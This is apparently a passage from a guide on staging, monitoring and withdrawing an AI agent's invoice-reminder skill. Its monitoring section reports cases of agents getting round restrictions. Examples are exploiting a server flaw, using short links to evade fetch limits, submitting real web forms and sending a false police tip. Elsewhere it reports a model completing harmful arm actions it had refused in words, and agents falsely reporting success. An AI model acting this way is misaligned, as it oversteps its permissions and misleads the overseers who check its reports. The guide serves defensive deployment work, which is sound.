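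*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) collects results for other programs that agents developed in simulation. ReSkill transferred its programs to a robot without changing them. The programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones, so the failure rate rose from 10 to 22.5 percent. In another project, programs that had solved 10 tasks in simulation solved 8 of them on a robot. The worst result came from robotic endoscopy, in which a machine guides a camera into the body. A replay of recorded data appeared to support one controller, but all 16 physical attempts with it ended in an emergency stop. An agent then revised the controller using physical results that people had labelled, and over four versions the controller's successes rose from 2 to 17 in 21 attempts.

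These figures don't predict how well an invoice skill will transfer, because a ledger has no friction or blurred camera images. The endoscopy result is still a warning against relying on replays of reminders the firm's bookkeeper has already sent. SimEX, a robot system, uses a few physical trials to correct its simulator. The firm should likewise add any surprise from real use, such as a customer who pays two invoices with one transfer, to its practice ledger.

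### Stages of release

The firm can give the agent more power one stage at a time, and only when the previous stage has produced good evidence.

| Stage | What happens with the invoice skill | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copied data | The agent works in the sandbox on a fresh copy of the real ledger, and no mail leaves | Over several weeks, including a month end, its messages match a list that the bookkeeper drew up separately |
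| 2. Proposals | The agent lists whom to remind and for how much, and the bookkeeper sends the emails | 100 proposals in a row that needed no change to a name or sum |
| 3. Read-only access | The agent reads the live sheets, and the bookkeeper still sends the emails | No attempt to read or change anything else, and correct results when a sheet changes or a service fails |
| 4. Reversible actions | The agent saves drafts in the mail account | Correct drafts, and a rehearsal in which somebody deletes a whole batch |
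| 5. Irreversible actions with confirmation | The agent sends each email after the bookkeeper confirms it | 300 emails that needed no correction, and a test of whether the bookkeeper notices planted errors |
| 6. Capped volume without confirmation | The agent sends up to 20 emails a day | To raise the cap, a longer record of emails that somebody has checked |

The harness and the mail proxy should enforce each stage by changing the agent's permissions, because the agent could ignore an instruction in SKILL.md.

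The copy in stage 1 keeps the real names and sums, because a problem may not have shown up with the invented ones, so it needs a sandbox that no data can leave. In stage 2, the bookkeeper should sometimes work out the list before looking at the agent's version, since it is easy to agree with an answer already on the screen.

Good results at one stage are fairly weak evidence about the next, so an agent that makes sensible proposals may still act badly once it has access. Li and colleagues describe a test in which agents reliably approved valid actions when given all the evidence, but did far worse on the same cases when they had to collect the evidence and act themselves. In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra declined all 15 hazardous instructions when researchers asked whether it would carry them out with a robot arm. When it controlled the arm, it refused none of them and completed the harm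 in 4.

As in the admission test, the firm should count harm separately from failure at every stage. On one safety benchmark in the survey, robot controllers with success rates above 90 percent were unsafe in 18 to 28 percent of their runs.

Published work supports some of these stages much better than others. The robot experiments test the step from simulation to real equipment. Li and colleagues address confirmation with a system for trapped-ion experiments, in which a command reaches the hardware only if it carries a token tied to its exact contents. The system issues the token after a simulated run stays within set limits or an operator approves the command. The firm could do the same with emails, so the agent can't change a message after the bookkeeper confirms it.

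Evidence also supports enforcing limits outside the model. In 110 simulated drone trials designed to break a boundary, the model declined 48 commands and a separate server blocked the other 62. In an industrial study that included 22 tasks with no answer, a small model submitted made-up plans for 21 of them, and a separate acceptance program rejected all 21. An agent therefore shouldn't decide when it is ready for the next stage.

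The other stages are based mainly on engineering practice. Anthropic's advice to start with fake data and its argument that companies can use an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one with write access both come from experience rather than experiments. No published study seems to have tested whether all six stages prevent more harm than a shorter sequence, and the figure of 100 proposals in the table is a judgement. A firm could reasonably combine stages 2 and 3 if the ledger contains little private data.

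### What a clean record still allows

Suppose the agent has written 300 reminders under supervision, and none was wrong. A message that the bookkeeper corrected before sending would count as wrong, because without her the error would have reached the customer. The 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is then about 1 percent, by the zero-failure formula from the admission test.

For a company that sends 200 reminders a day, this limit allows two wrong messages a day. With a cap of 20 reminders a day, it allows one every five days. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 messages are too few to establish that.

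The same arithmetic gives a rule for raising the cap. If n messages have gone out without an error and the firm will tolerate at most w wrong ones a day, then:

daily cap = w × n / 3

With w = 0.2 (one wrong message every five days) and n = 300, the cap is 20. To raise it to 200 at the same tolerance, the firm needs 3,000 clean messages. Emails from stage 6 count towards this total only if somebody checks them afterwards, because an unchecked email may contain an error that nobody noticed.

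All of this assumes that the supervised messages resemble those in real use. At 20 a day, the firm could collect 300 messages in three weeks and miss the end of the month, when many invoices may fall due together. Those messages might also include no disputes or attacks. If the firm changes the model, it has to start counting again.

The calculation also treats messages as independent, but messages in one batch share the same ledger and script, so a renamed column could spoil all 20 at once. If faults mostly affect whole batches, 300 messages in daily batches of 20 amount to only 15 trials, and the upper limit is about 18 percent of batches.

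### Whether human approval works

Confirmation protects customers only if the person confirming reads the message. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93 percent of its requests, and concluded that people pay less attention to each request as the number grows. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often.

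One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Claude Code's sandbox cut approval requests by 84 percent because it made many actions harmless enough to run without approval. A sandbox can't make a sent email harmless, so the firm will have to find other ways to reduce the bookkeeper's work.

Another remedy is to have a separate model approve or block commands, as Claude Code's auto mode does. It misses about 17 percent of overeager actions, meaning those that go beyond what the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless actions. Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

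If a checker caught wrong reminders at the same rate, it would reduce the worst case under the 20-message cap from one wrong reminder every five days to about one a month. It would probably catch fewer, because Anthropic measured how well the checker recognises excessive actions by a coding agent, and a reminder for £900 instead of £500 doesn't look excessive. An ordinary program can check the amount more reliably by recalculating it from the ledger.

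The firm should therefore leave the arithmetic to a program and show the bookkeeper what requires judgement, such as a customer's note that may dispute the bill. Each request should show the recipient, the balance, the payments already subtracted and any notes on the account.

The firm can also test how well approval works by mixing 20 deliberately wrong drafts in with the genuine ones over a month, with the mail proxy set to block them even if the bookkeeper approves them. If she catches only 12, the firm shouldn't rely on her to stop real errors. Even if she catches all 20, she could still be missing up to about 14 percent of such errors.

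### What monitoring should look for

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took during tests and everyday work at the company. The known cases had little effect outside the company, and Anthropic considers them much less serious than the July break-ins. A firm can learn from them because an agent might act similarly while trying to finish an ordinary job. The second and third columns of the table apply them to the invoice agent.

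| What Claude did | A comparable action by the invoice agent | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Enters a command in the ledger's search box | Any command or program other than the approved script |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Files a debt claim on a court's website | Anything submitted outside the mail proxy |
| Worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee | Looks for a copy of a locked contacts sheet | A refusal followed by another attempt to get the same data |
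| Used link-shortening services to get round limits in its fetch tool | Hides a blocked address behind a short link | The final destination of every link |

Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the actions during tests included visa forms and a false tip to the police. A test can therefore affect real people if the agent can reach real websites, which is another reason to keep the network closed in stage 1.

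The invoice skill's manifest should block most of the actions in the table. Blocked attempts are still worth recording, because an agent that keeps looking for a way round a restriction may find one that the manifest doesn't cover. The monitor should examine the order of events. One refused request may be a mistake, but if the agent then tries three other routes to the same file, that is a reason to stop the run.

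Logs of actions can't reveal every problem. Anthropic notes that if hidden instructions trick an agent into sending data out, the log may show only a successful, permitted call. The firm therefore needs to check results too. Each evening, a program could compare the day's emails with the ledger as it stood when each was sent. The firm should also track bounced messages and replies such as "I have already paid". It could add an invented customer to the real ledger, with an inbox the firm controls, and check that each reminder sent there is correct.

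These checks have to be independent of the agent. Li and colleagues describe a simulated robot agent that built its own success detector from 16 practice runs. The detector then reported success 699 times and was wrong in 91 percent of those cases, and the agent saved these verdicts in its memory as facts. Its final score was 4.6 percent, compared with 15.5 and 23.6 percent for two other runs with the same set-up. In a study of robots that take apart car batteries, 11 of 13 failures on the harder task were false reports of success, in which the agent recorded screws as removed when they were still in place.

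A monitor that raises too many alarms can also do harm. According to a calculation in one robot study from the survey, even a detector that caught every failure would do more harm than good if its false alarm rate exceeded 2 to 3 percent, because of the unnecessary resets. A real monitor with a 7.25 percent false alarm rate did worse than no monitor. The firm can tolerate a higher rate, because a false alarm only delays a reminder by a day. But if the bookkeeper gets dozens of alarms a week, she will probably start dismissing them, as users did with approval requests.

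### Withdrawing a skill

Jiang and colleagues say that a skill's normal life includes being monitored for changes and failures, and being retired when necessary. ASPIRE has no step for either. Its verifier checks a skill once, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some entries may later become outdated or misleading.

The firm should decide in advance what will lead it to withdraw the invoice skill. Some events call for an immediate stop:

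- A customer receives somebody else's data or a message meant for somebody else.
- The agent repeatedly tries to get round a restriction.
- The skill's files no longer match the approved version.
- A skill that it calls turns out to be malicious.

The firm should pause and test again if bounces and complaints rise suddenly, or if the model or a dependency changes. It should also pause after a single wrong sum, because the same cause may affect the next batch, even though one error changes the statistics very little. If the error came after 399 correct messages, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 1.2 percent, close to where it was after the first 300.

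Removing the skill from the library isn't enough to stop it, because an agent that has already loaded the instructions can keep following them. The firm should therefore work from the outside in:

1. Block sending at the mail proxy and cancel the agent's access token.
2. End any running sessions, and delete scheduled jobs and emails waiting to go out.
3. Quarantine the skill and have the harness refuse that version.
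4. Find every skill that calls it and suspend those too, or at least the parts that need it.
5. Have the bookkeeper send urgent reminders by hand until a repaired version has passed its tests and gone back through the stages.

The stop control has to work without the agent's cooperation and from wherever the responsible person happens to be, which Summer Yue's did not.

Step 4 needs an up-to-date record of which skills call which. Tziafas and Kasaei's library can trace the skills that a piece of code depends on. Text skills are harder to trace because one may include an instruction such as "send the usual reminders" without naming the invoice skill. The firm should search for such phrases as well. If a skill for closing the monthly accounts ends by sending reminders, the agent may try to write the emails itself while the invoice skill is in quarantine, so the block at the proxy has to come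 first. The skills that the invoice skill calls, such as `read-ledger`, can stay in use unless they caused the fault.

The firm then has to find out what the skill did. For each run, the firm should have kept the versions of the skill, model and harness, a copy of the ledger data the agent read, every action the agent tried, and the name of anyone who confirmed a message. The mail proxy should add the run's number to its own record of each email. The firm can then list every message sent under the faulty version, recalculate the sums and identify the customers who need a correction. A person should send the corrections, since a second wrong email would do further harm.

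Looking for such runs afterwards is much harder without an index. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the review behind the company's July disclosure missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the set in August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A small firm will have far fewer records, but it can make the same mistake by searching only the runs where it expects a problem. It should start with every run that loaded the faulty version, including those that looked successful.
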